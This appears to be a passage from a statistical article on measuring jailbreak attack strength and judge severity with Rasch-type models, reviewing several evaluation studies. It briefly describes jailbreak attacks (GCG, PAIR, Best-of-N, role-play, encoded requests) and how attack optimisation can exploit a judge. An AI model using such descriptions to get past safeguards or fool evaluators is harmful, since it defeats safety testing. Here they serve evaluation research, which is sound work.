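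In an example with 300 responses, the model predicts that a judge will accept 90 of the first hundred, 50 of the second and 10 of the third. The three judges in the table each accept 150 responses in total, so a Rasch model gives them the same severity.

| Judge's behaviour | Accepts, of the 90% group | Of the 50% group | Of the 10% group | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 90 | 50 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
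| Ignores the response | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| Sharper than the model predicts | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

High values suggest that a judge's verdicts are only weakly related to how far the response went toward success, as measured by the rest of the panel's verdicts. Low values suggest that a judge separates successes from failures more sharply than the model predicts. They do not distort the severity estimate, but they suggest that the judges differ in discrimination.

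A high outfit with a normal infit comes from a few very unexpected verdicts. If the first judge also grades 100 plain refusals, each with a 1% chance of acceptance, and accepts five because they mention weapons, each of those five adds 99 to the sum of *z*². Outfit rises to 1.99, but infit only reaches 1.09. The remedy is to read the five responses, since they will usually have something in common.

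*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* flags raters whose mean-squares fall outside the conventional limits of 0.5 and 1.5. These limits are reasonable for a first look, but a response-level fit with eight judges estimates a separate value for each response from only eight verdicts. This makes the residuals too small, so the average mean-square is closer to 7/8 than to 1. The analyst can find better limits by simulating verdicts from the fitted model, refitting the model to them, and recording how much the mean-squares vary by chance.

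Neither statistic can detect a mistake that all the judges share, because the value of each response is estimated from those judges' ratings. Both statistics can also look normal for a judge that is too lenient on one attack and too severe on another.

### Judge-by-attack terms

To test for that pattern directly, the analyst adds a term for each combination of judge and attack:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_n - C_j - I_{ja}$$

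Here *I*ⱼₐ is the extra severity of judge *j* on responses to attack *a*. The terms have to sum to zero across the attacks for each judge and across the judges for each attack. Because of the second constraint, if every judge is too lenient on the same attack, the model treats the whole effect as attack strength.

With two judges, the analyst can run the test without special software by checking whether their disagreements split in the same ratio on each attack or target model. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier's disagreements with the human split into 5 misses and 6 additions on Llama-2, but 16 misses and no additions on Llama-3. If the true ratio were the same for both target models, a difference this large would occur about 0.2% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The classifier's severity therefore probably differs between the two sets of responses. The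 target model may not be the reason, since most of the Llama-3 misses came from requests for misinformation. Also including a judge-by-category term would help separate the two explanations.

With eight judges and ten attacks, the model needs 63 interaction terms, and about three would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Each term also relies on the disagreements within one attack. A study needs about 250 disagreements on each attack to have 80% power to detect a half-logit change in the gap between two judges from one attack to another. If the two judges disagreed as often as refusal matching and the human annotator did, that would require more than 7,000 responses per attack.

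Few studies have that many, so it makes sense to group attacks into families, such as role-play, encoded requests and optimised suffixes, before looking at the verdicts. The analyst can also treat the interactions as random draws with a common spread, by adding the term `(1 | judge:attack)` in lme4. The estimated spread is then a single measure of how far severity varies from attack to attack. The analyst can ignore a spread of 0.1 logits, but if it is 1 logit, a judge's overall severity is a poor guide to its severity on any particular attack.

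### The Haiku and Sonnet reversal

Chouldechova and colleagues quote a clear reversal from an attack study on 2024 Claude models, which newer models have since replaced. The study's two judges were a set of rules and a prompted ChatGPT model. The table's last two rows give the best fit of a statistical model in which the judges differ only in severity. The fit assumes that all four rates come from the same number of requests.

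| | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based judge | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT judge | 64% | 36% |
| Gap between judges, in logits | +1.73 | −0.17 |
| Severity-only fit, rule-based judge | 35% | 29% |
| Severity-only fit, ChatGPT judge | 53% | 47% |

The ChatGPT judge was much more lenient than the rule-based judge on Haiku and slightly more severe on Sonnet. No single severity can produce both gaps. The best fit makes the ChatGPT judge about 0.76 logits more lenient on both models, and its predictions differ from every published rate by 11 percentage points. It also ranks Haiku as the weaker model under both judges, although the rule-based judge found the opposite.

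The two gaps differ by 1.90 logits. If each rate came from 50 requests, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Averaging over unlike responses is harder to rule out. It can shrink a gap between judges but can't reverse its sign, and with 50 requests the −0.17 gap would be indistinguishable from zero. Sonnet might also have produced few borderline responses. Verdicts on individual responses would show whether the two judges disagreed about Sonnet in both directions or hardly disagreed.

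The same appendix describes an even larger gap for a jailbreak called PAP-top5. Matching refusal phrases gave an ASR of zero on every target model, while another judge gave up to 43% on GPT models. Because one rate is zero, the gap is infinite in logits.

Researchers can remove the cause of some interactions before fitting the model. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks with meaningless suffixes may lead target models to produce confused text, which common judges mistake for harmful content. In one study, the judge flagged responses containing only unknown-word or end-of-text markers, and the researchers filtered them out. Fitting an interaction term instead would have made this error look like a property of the attack.

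### Discrimination

Judges can also differ in how sharply they tell success from failure. Giving each judge its own discrimination *a*ⱼ changes the model to

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_j(\theta_n - C_j)$$

The Rasch model is the special case in which every *a*ⱼ equals 1. If two judges both have a severity of zero but have discriminations of 2 and 0.5, the first accepts 88% of responses at θ = +1 and 12% at θ = −1, while the second accepts 62% and 38%. The first judge is more lenient with the stronger responses and more severe with the weaker ones, so neither judge is more severe overall.

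In a fit with judge-by-attack terms, an interaction can appear because a judge has a different discrimination or because it applies a different criterion to certain attacks. Plotting each judge's terms against attack strength can help distinguish the two. If the terms rise or fall steadily as attacks get stronger, the judge probably has a different discrimination. If they are scattered, a different criterion is more likely.

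A likelihood-ratio test compares the log-likelihoods of the two models, both fitted by marginal estimation. Giving each of eight judges its own discrimination adds seven parameters, because either one discrimination or the spread of θ has to be fixed. The improvement is significant at the 5% level if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 14.1. With thousands of responses, even trivial differences in discrimination will be significant, and a wrong assumption about the distribution of θ can also make discriminations appear to differ. A useful second test is to check which model better predicts verdicts left out of the fit.

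If human labels are available, a simpler measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen true success above a randomly chosen failure. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Moving a judge's cutoff changes its severity but not its AUROC, so correcting for severity can't help a judge whose AUROC is close to 0.5.

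### Four judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes jailbreak judges in roughly that condition. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-32B. They sent the requests plainly, with repeated sampling, and with four attacks. The attacks were GCG; GCG-REINFORCE, a variant that also uses a judge's feedback; PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request; and Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered copies of the request.

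People rated the responses from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful. They judged whether the target model complied, even if its instructions would not have worked. The research team labelled 2,370 responses. Hired labellers, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled another 4,272. Reviewers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of their harmful-or-harmless decisions. The team then tested four judges against the labels: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

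To compare attacks and target models, the researchers balanced the data so that half the responses in each combination were harmful, which left 2,746 responses. Guessing would then be right 50% of the time. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. With about 137 responses in an average combination, the 13-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is only suggestive. Both figures are still poor.

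JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, so no cutoff would have made it a good judge there. Averaging several judges' scores also did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings.

The study also looked for errors that judges share. It selected the responses that three judges all got wrong and measured the fourth judge's accuracy on them. Judges that were right on 51% to 59% of the whole set were right on only 17% to 30% of these responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes this drop to failures that are not specific to any one judge.

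General leniency could produce the same numbers. For example, if four judges each accept 80% of responses as harmful at random, they are right half the time on a balanced set. When three of them are all wrong, the response is harmless in about 98% of cases, and the fourth judge is then right only 21% of the time. Their mistakes coincide because they all accept most responses, not because they find the same responses difficult. Running the test separately on harmful and harmless responses would separate the two explanations. The study has other evidence of shared mistakes, since the judges almost unanimously contradicted the human labels on several requests.

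Errors like these inflate some attacks more than others. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the request is normally counted as a success if the judge accepts any of them. A judge that accepts only 0.1% of failures has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 1,000 failed attempts. The researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that are truly harmful. In an example on the smallest Gemma model, this moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. Similarly, attacks that optimise against a judge's score may find responses that score well without being harmful. A severity term can't correct either problem, because the size of the error depends on the number of attempts or on which judge guided the attack. Fitting the model to individual responses solves the first problem, while the second requires a scoring judge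 that wasn't used in the attack.

The title makes a broader claim about judges than the data support. The researchers labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that judges usually get right. If StrongREJECT flags 10% of all responses, and another judge is right on 55% of those and 99% of the rest, that judge's overall accuracy is about 95%. The low accuracy therefore describes difficult cases, though it is still a serious problem because the flagged responses matter most for an ASR. The selection also leaves out every success that StrongREJECT missed, so the precision correction can only lower an ASR.

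The criterion may also explain some of the poor accuracy. If a judge's criterion is whether instructions could cause harm, the judge will reject useless instructions that the human labellers counted as harmful.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, although the two batches add up to 6,642. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total, when they would be 22%. This share is StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled set, and 22% seems more likely because the paper reports fewer responses at higher harm scores. It gives the judges' average accuracy as both 57% and 53%. None of this changes the AUROC values, which don't depend on the share of harmful responses, but anyone reusing the precision corrections should recompute them from the released data.

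### Evidence for a mostly constant gap

A severity correction looks more promising in a much larger comparison of target models. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) scored 79 models with two judges. One matched refusal phrases, and the other, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the response gave substantive help. On the 493 attack prompts that both judges covered, the mean ASR was 51.3% under the phrase matcher and 22.6% under GPT-4o-mini. These averages differ by 1.28 logits.

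Despite this gap, the two judges ranked the models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87. The phrase matcher also seems to have been more lenient on nearly every model. The average absolute difference between the two ASRs (28.8 points) almost equals the difference between their means (28.7 points), and it would be clearly larger if the gap had often changed sign.

Even with a correlation of 0.87, the judges would order about one in six pairs of models differently if the ASRs roughly follow a bell curve. The 79 models range from very safe to very vulnerable, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among a few similar models. The comparison also pools all the prompts, so it can't show whether the gap between the judges changes with the attack.

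The size of an effect can depend on the judge even when its direction doesn't. Helm and colleagues tested a defence that puts an example refusal before each prompt. An example optimised on the most similar model worked better than one optimised on another model from the same provider, by 4.1 percentage points under the phrase matcher and 0.9 under GPT-4o-mini.

### Mixed evidence from summaries and harm categories

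The fit to summary ratings shows that a Rasch model can fit well overall and still miss differences between kinds of judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* averaged the absolute residuals for each summary on each of four dimensions, separately for human and language-model raters. A high average means that the ratings were far from the Rasch model's predictions, even after accounting for summary quality and rater severity. The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but their average residuals correlated at only 0.15.

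The mismatch depended on the dimension. The study split each group's averages at the median. Of the ratings for consistency, which require checking facts against the source, 75% fell in the difficult half for language models and 51% for humans. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Removing raters with an infit or outfit outside 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the correlation further, to 0.11, so a few poor raters can't explain the mismatch. The match between the groups also stayed weak when the study added a term for each rater on each dimension.

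Residuals are partly random and the study did not correct for this, so some of the low correlation must come from chance. Even so, the differences between dimensions are large. For jailbreaks, the equivalent warning sign would be a category of requests on which the automated judges have large residuals and the human annotators have small ones.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) reports such a dependence on the subject. Six language models judged whether GPT-4o-mini's responses to two sets of English prompts were safe. On 56 prompts about violence, crime and similar harms, their verdicts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. On 300 prompts that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, alpha was −0.04, so agreement was no better than chance.

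Alpha also falls when judges differ only in severity, so the second figure doesn't prove that they used different criteria. But Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other five judges did not. All six gave similar verdicts on the violence prompts, so a single severity for Haiku would be wrong for at least one of the two sets.

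Alpha also varied by language on the violence prompts, from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. This is a reason to treat attacks that translate the request as a separate family. The evidence is indirect, since the responses all came from one model without jailbreaks, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels.

### Whether to keep the second parameter

If judges differ in discrimination, one response is to add a discrimination parameter for each judge to the model. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue for doing this with the items in safety benchmarks. They fitted six benchmarks with a model that gives each item its own difficulty and discrimination, and rejected the Rasch model because safety items vary too much in how well they separate safe models from unsafe ones. The standard deviation of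 the discriminations ranged from 46% to 97% of their mean across the benchmarks, and was 61% for HarmBench.

This is weaker evidence against the Rasch model than it first appears. Two of the three benchmarks with the widest spread had only 29 models, and estimates from so few models are noisy, which widens the spread. The fitted model closely reproduced each item's average safety score, but a Rasch model would too, because it matches the item totals. Spagliardi and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of their model with a Rasch model. Their estimates also ranked the target models almost exactly as the raw safety scores did, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97. A Rasch model always reproduces the raw ranking in a complete dataset, so the second parameter changed the ranking little.

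The discriminations were also estimated for benchmark items, not judges. On the four benchmarks where a language model assessed the responses, an item may have had a low discrimination because the assessor handled it badly. Judges may need separate discriminations even more than items do, since a panel can include anything from a phrase list to a classifier trained for the task. Discriminations are also easier to estimate for judges, because each judge rates a thousand or more responses, while each benchmark item was answered by at most 82 models.

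Proponents of Rasch models treat misfit as information about the instrument. If a judge's verdicts are only loosely related to success, they would find out why and repair or replace the judge. Adding a second parameter removes the misfit from the statistics but leaves the bad judge in the panel. It also gives up the property that made the scale attractive, which is that the gap between two responses is the same number of logits under every judge.

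A further objection to using separate discriminations for jailbreak judges is that they give more weight to sharper judges, and without human labels, sharpness can only be estimated from agreement with the rest of the panel. If five of eight judges share a mistake, the model gives them high discriminations and gives a low one to any judge that got it right. A human annotator on the same panel could lose influence in this way.

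The Rasch reply seems right about what to report, but the two-parameter model is still worth fitting as a check. If both models put the attacks in the same order and at similar distances, the Rasch severities are safe to use. Otherwise, the analyst has to examine the judges whose discriminations are far from average before publishing either set of estimates. The analyst can't always repair a judge, for instance when its verdicts come from someone else's paper, and must then either report its severity separately for each kind of attack or leave it out.

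### When to report a severity

Nobody has established cutoffs for jailbreak judges, so the limits below are starting points. A team should set its own limits before it sees which attacks those limits favour.

- **Report one severity per judge** if infit and outfit stay within the simulated limits, no judge's severity changes by more than about half a logit between attack families, and the attacks keep their order when the model includes interactions and discriminations. Half a logit moves a success rate of 50% to 62%. A study that wants to interpret smaller differences between attacks needs a tighter limit. The standard errors also have to be small enough to detect a change of that size. Otherwise the study should say that it could not test for interactions.
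- **Report severities by attack family** if a judge's severity changes by more than that but the judge still separates successes from failures within each family. The same applies to target models and categories of request. A comparison between families then needs human labels from each one, because the verdicts can't show which judge is right about the difference.
- **Drop a judge** if it returns the same verdict for everything, if its estimated discrimination is near zero, or if its AUROC against human labels can't be distinguished from 0.5 in a sample large enough to detect a useful judge. If it fails on only one family, drop it from that family. Disagreement with the other judges is not enough by itself, since the others may share a mistake. The study should publish the dropped judge's verdicts and give the main comparison both with and without them.

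## Placing attacks and judges on one scale

A many-facet Rasch fit gives every attack, request, target model and judge a value in logits, so an analyst can plot them all on one scale. This plot, called a *variable map* or Wright map, has logits on its vertical axis and a column for each facet. *Analyzing rater severity in a freshman composition course using many facet Rasch* includes a typical one, with student ability in one column and rater severity in another. The map below uses invented values.

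| Logits | Attacks | Requests | Target models | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | Role-play | | | Severe |
| +1.0 | | Weapons | | |
| +0.5 | Suffix | | Model X | |
| 0 | | Fraud | | Middle |
| −0.5 | Encoding | | Model Y | |
| −1.0 | | Fake reviews | | |
| −1.5 | | | | Lenient |

A higher position means a stronger attack, a harder request, a more robust target model or a more severe judge. Winsteps' *Table 6.0 All facet summary* explains that in the maps printed by the program Facets, a plus or minus sign before a facet's name shows the facet's direction. Here only the attacks would have a plus, because they are the only facet where a higher position raises the odds of a success verdict.

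### What a distance means

A judge's position is the attack strength at which it returns "success" half the time when the request and target model are both at zero. The suffix attack, at +0.5, is one logit below the severe judge, at +1.5, so the log-odds of success are −1 and the judge returns "success" 27% of the time. The lenient judge is two logits below the attack and returns "success" 88% of the time. For any other request or target model, the analyst also subtracts its value. With the weapons request and Model X, the severe judge's log-odds fall to 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −2.5, which is a probability of 8%.

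The 27% applies to a request and a target model at zero, so it isn't the attack success rate (ASR). On average across the six combinations of request and target model on this map, the severe judge marks the suffix attack as successful 30% of the time. The difference between the two figures grows as the requests spread further apart.

Distances within a column are simpler to interpret. Role-play is one logit above the suffix attack, so its odds of success are 2.72 times as high, whichever of the three judges scores the responses.

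The judges' column spans three logits and the attacks' column only two, so the weakest attack under the lenient judge succeeds more often (73%) than the strongest attack under the severe one (50%). Winsteps makes a similar comparison for a published map of interviews, where the interviewers' range is about half the candidates'. On that map, the best candidate with the most severe interviewer would still be ahead of the worst candidate with the most lenient one, by about half the distance between the two candidates. Winsteps concludes that they would do about equally well, but that would be true if the ranges were equal.

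The rule that an attack at a judge's own height succeeds half the time holds only for success/failure verdicts. On a 0-to-2 scale with thresholds of −1 and +1, a judge gives such an attack the top score only 21% of the time. The attack has to be 1.11 logits higher to get the top score half the time. Facets adds a rating-scale column where a reader can look up the expected rating for any sum of positions. Judges with their own thresholds each need a separate column.

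The target model resists the attack and the judge only rates the response, so an attack placed above a judge has not beaten it. When an attack and a judge are at the same height, both verdicts are equally likely, but the two have no property in common. Two judges can be close together on the map and still accept mostly different responses, as OpenAI Moderation and the human annotator did in the experiment by Wan and colleagues.

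A map also looks more precise than the estimates behind it. Facets prints elements with slightly different values on the same line, and it puts elements with extreme scores at the end of the column regardless of their estimates. Drawing an interval around each point helps show the uncertainty. In the same experiment, the interval for Llama Guard 3's severity would be longer than the whole attack column above.

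### When one ruler is justified

The distances have this meaning only if shared responses link all the judges, each judge's severity stays about the same across attacks, and the verdicts reflect a single underlying quality. The analyst also has to name the target models and requests, because an attack's strength is a kind of average over them.

Eckes writes in the Council of Europe chapter that Rasch measures are comparable, with an examinee's measure independent of the particular raters and tasks, only if the data fit the model well enough and all the tasks measure the same quality. In the approach that *Rating the Raters* follows, researchers describe this quality before they collect any ratings, including how it varies from low to high, and then write survey items for different parts of that range.

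Jailbreak studies could do the same by choosing example responses for several heights on the map, such as a plain refusal, general background, a partly usable answer and a complete one. If the fitted values put the examples in a different order from the one the team expected, the scale probably measures something other than what was intended.

### Why the zero and the unit change

Centring makes the zero depend on which elements are in the fit, so even two fits to the same material can have different zeros. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted its human and language-model raters separately, and centred the raters in each fit. A severity of zero therefore means "average for a human" in one fit and "average for a language model" in the other. If the language models were more lenient as a group, the difference would appear in the thresholds rather than in their severities.

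A Rasch model sets every judge's discrimination to 1, so the size of its unit, the logit, depends on how sharply the verdicts separate strong attacks from weak ones. If one panel separates them twice as sharply as another, the same two attacks will be twice as far apart on its scale. Distances also shrink if the model omits the request term, and joint estimation stretches them.

Other item response models use a different unit. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated the abilities of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, assuming that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. One unit on their scale is therefore roughly one standard deviation among the tested models. They also call this unit a logit, but it isn't comparable with a logit of attack strength from a Rasch fit.

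### Linking two fits

The simplest way to put two studies on one scale is to pool their verdicts and fit the model once. If the old verdicts are unavailable, or the old values have to stay as published, the analyst needs elements that appear in both fits. Suppose that from the first fit to the second, the shared judges rise by *c* on average, the shared requests by *d* and the shared target models by *r*. The predicted log-odds *A* − *D* − *R* − *C* must stay the same, so every attack has risen by

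$$a = c + d + r$$

For example, three shared judges have severities of −0.8, 0.1 and 0.7 in the first fit and −0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 in the second. They rose by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, so *c* is 0.43. If the shared requests fell by 0.20 and the shared target models rose by 0.10, *a* is 0.33. An attack at 1.00 in the second fit would then be at 0.67 on the first scale. Using the judges alone would put it at 0.57.

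With only three judges, *c* has a standard error of about 0.12. This error shifts all the transferred attacks by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons among them, but it does affect every comparison between an old attack and a new one.

Before using such a shift, the analyst should plot the second set of values against the first. Points close to a line with a slope of 1 support a simple shift. A different slope means the unit has changed. A single point far from the line suggests one judge or target model has changed, and the analyst should leave that judge or model out of the link. In the example, the third judge rose by much less than the other two, possibly because of noise or an update by the provider.

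The summary ratings show how a link could fail. Humans and language models rated the same summaries, which would normally be enough to connect the two fits, but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Some of the scatter is estimation error, but a constant shift would still poorly describe how the two scales relate.

Another method is to *anchor* the shared elements, which means fixing them at their old values while the program estimates everything else. Thresholds need to be anchored too. According to Winsteps' *Rating (or partial credit) scale (or Response model) =*, Facets keeps a threshold at the entered value only if the user marks it with an "A". Otherwise it treats the value as a starting point and estimates a new one, so the scale can move without warning.

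A target model that a company serves over the internet makes a weak link because its behavior can change over time. Stored responses avoid this problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one such service twice, two months apart, and its verdicts on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, changed on 33.6% of items, compared with the 2.0% they expected from ordinary variation. The size of the real change is unclear because repeated runs on that benchmark typically disagreed on 25% of items.

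### A working example from a reasoning benchmark

The best demonstration of a shared scale comes from *GIM*, the reasoning benchmark whose statistical model includes a term for the judge. It tested 53 configurations, nearly all of them a model at a particular reasoning budget, on 820 problems. Each configuration tried each problem five times, and each of five language models judged every usable answer, so the design was almost fully crossed.

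The judges gave scores between 0 and 1. *GIM* averages the repeated attempts, converts each average to a logit *y* and fits

$$y_{ijk} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j) + \gamma_k + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

where θ is the ability of configuration *i*, *b* and *a* are the difficulty and discrimination of problem *j*, γ is the leniency of judge *k*, and ε is random error. The five leniencies sum to zero.

The researchers then estimated each configuration's ability from one judge at a time, with and without subtracting that judge's leniency, and compared these estimates with those from all five judges.

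| Judge | Leniency | Bias, uncorrected | Bias, corrected | Mean absolute error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.56 | +0.36 | +0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.49 | +0.32 | +0.05 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.12 |

If one team used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and another used Claude 4.5 Haiku, their uncorrected estimates for the same model would differ by 0.71 logits on average. Correcting for known offsets reduces this difference to 0.09 logits. Errors for individual configurations are larger than this remaining bias because the judges still disagree about particular models. These errors can move a configuration by up to three places in the ranking.

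The test is somewhat generous because it used the same 53 configurations that the offsets came from. In a separate check, the researchers left one configuration out, refitted the benchmark and then scored that configuration. Its ability changed by at most 0.063 logits, which is reassuring about the problems but not about using a single judge.

The leniencies and the abilities are in different units. Dividing the change in bias by the judge's leniency gives 0.56 for all five judges, so one logit of leniency moves the estimated ability by 0.56. The judges' spread of 1.10 logits is therefore about 0.62 on the ability scale. This is 18% of the range of published abilities, not the "about a third" that *GIM* gives.

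The mismatch arises because γ is outside the bracket that *a* multiplies. A leniency of 0.56 equals 0.28 units of ability on a problem with a discrimination of 2, but 1.12 units on a problem with a discrimination of 0.5. A judge in this model therefore has no single position on the ability scale, and placing it on a variable map requires averaging the conversion across problems. In a Rasch model every discrimination is 1, so the mismatch disappears.

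A judge outside the panel of five has no known offset, so the model cannot place it on the scale or correct its scores. Adding one would mean collecting its scores on the benchmark's answers and refitting the model. A new jailbreak judge would likewise have to rate stored responses that the existing judges had already rated.

The GIM judges had an easier task than most jailbreak judges. They all had the same instructions, and most problems came with a list of specific points to check. On these points, pairs of judges had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.82. The judges in the experiment by Wan and colleagues used different criteria, and their kappas against the human rater ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. A constant offset will probably describe jailbreak judges less well unless they first adopt a common criterion. The GIM scale also ranks models rather than attacks, and it isn't anchored to human scores.

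### Whether safety is one quality

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether eight safety benchmarks measure the same thing. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. If the benchmarks all measured one general safety ability, a single factor would explain most of the differences between models. One factor explained 47% of the differences, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

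| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Prompted or fine-tuned language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text similarity, trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Phrase matching |

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that refuses a lot does well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. These two effects would partly cancel out in an average over both benchmarks.

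The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for any exact number. In a second analysis, which used individual prompts instead of benchmark abilities, adding a second dimension improved the fit greatly and adding a third improved it less. Two dimensions scored best on one of the criteria. The researchers regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

Each benchmark in the table used its own judge, and the factors line up with the type of judge, a problem the paper doesn't resolve. The two benchmarks with phrase matching form one factor, and the four with language-model judges form another. The difference between "contextual harm" and "refusal strictness" may therefore come partly from the scoring. The opposite direction of OR-Bench-Hard is harder to explain this way, since it has the same type of judge as HarmBench. Running several judges on all eight benchmarks would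 separate the effect of the judge from that of the benchmark.

AdvBench and HarmBench fell under different factors, which is the most relevant result for a scale of attacks. Jailbreak papers often treat the two as interchangeable sources of harmful requests. If they measure different qualities, an attack may be strong on one and weak on the other, and a single position on the scale would hide this. The same may apply to smaller groups of requests, since abilities on five benchmarks of harmful behaviour correlated at only 0.57 on average.

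This inference is indirect because the study placed models rather than attacks on a scale, and most of its prompts were benchmark questions without a jailbreak. Models could differ along several dimensions even if attacks differed along only one. The study also covered truthfulness and excessive refusal, which jailbreak studies don't usually try to measure, so the 47% probably understates how much one dimension would explain in a narrower set of prompts.

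An analyst can test whether the attacks belong on one map by estimating their strengths separately for each benchmark or category of harm and plotting one set of estimates against another. If the points stay near a line, one map is enough. If the order of the attacks changes by more than the standard errors allow, separate maps are more accurate. The comparison is also worth repeating with judges that look for compliance and judges that look for harm, because those criteria may rank the attacks differently.

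Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether all the prompts in a benchmark discriminate equally, as a Rasch model requires. A likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch model scored better on seven of them under BIC, which penalises extra parameters heavily. With about 170 models and hundreds of prompts per benchmark, there is probably too little data to estimate each prompt's discrimination well. If requests do differ in discrimination, the distance between two attacks will depend partly on which requests a study includes.

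### Whether an attack has one strength

The additive model assigns each attack a single strength for all target models. This assumption fails if attacks rank differently on different target models.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this on models that were as alike as possible. They started from 75 language models with one billion parameters each, trained on 25 pretraining datasets with three runs per dataset that differed only in random seed. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used the classifier WildGuard to measure how often the model did not refuse.

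Part of the prompt set combined 91 fixed jailbreak templates with 300 harmful requests. Each template counts as an attack here. The correlations in the table are corrected for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

| Comparison between two models | Same pretraining run | New run on the same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of non-refusal rates across prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
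| Rank correlation of the 91 templates | 0.980 | 0.741 | 0.713 |
| Share of 10- to 20-point leads between templates that reverse | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

The best template on one model was also the best on another in 67% of pairs when both models came from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% when they came from different runs on the same data. A lead of more than 20 percentage points still reversed on a new run 8.9% of the time. An attack ranking from a single target model therefore partly reflects chance differences in that model's training.

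The additive model also missed interactions between templates and requests within each target model. Chang and colleagues gave every template and every request its own effect and subtracted both from the non-refusal rates. The remainders correlated at about 0.95 between models from the same pretraining run and at 0.42 between runs on the same data, so they weren't just noise. Some templates work especially well with some requests, and which pairs do so depends largely on the model. However, rates close to 0% or 100% can't follow an additive pattern, so fitting the effects in logits instead of percentages might leave smaller remainders.

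Chang and colleagues also checked their judge and found that it missed many refusals. Its average non-refusal rate was 52.8%, which an audit against human labels lowered to 27.8%. The main pattern held when the judge changed. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, and models from the same pretraining run again agreed more closely than models from different runs.

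It is unclear how far the results apply to the models that most jailbreak studies attack. The study's models have one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and all came from one family with one training recipe. Models from different developers may agree even less. Across prompts, the 150 models had an average correlation of only 0.64 with OLMo 2 1B, a released model of the same size. The templates were also fixed texts. Attacks such as GCG and PAIR adapt their text to the target model, so their strength could vary less across models, but the study doesn't test that.

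The practical remedy is to use several target models and estimate how much each attack's strength varies between them, which the term `(1 | attack:target)` does in lme4. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 logits and a study has five target models. If its claims extend to other models, each attack's average strength has an extra standard error of 0.8/√5 = 0.36. The extra standard error for the difference between two attacks is 0.51, so a half-logit lead on those five models would not be enough to predict which attack would be stronger on a sixth. A study that makes claims only about its own five models can leave this error out, but it should name those models in the map's caption.

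Using more target models makes the scale more stable. If the template rankings from any two models correlate at 0.71, as they did here for models trained on different data, template strengths averaged over five models should correlate at about 0.93 with those averaged over another five.

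## Anchoring the scale to human labels

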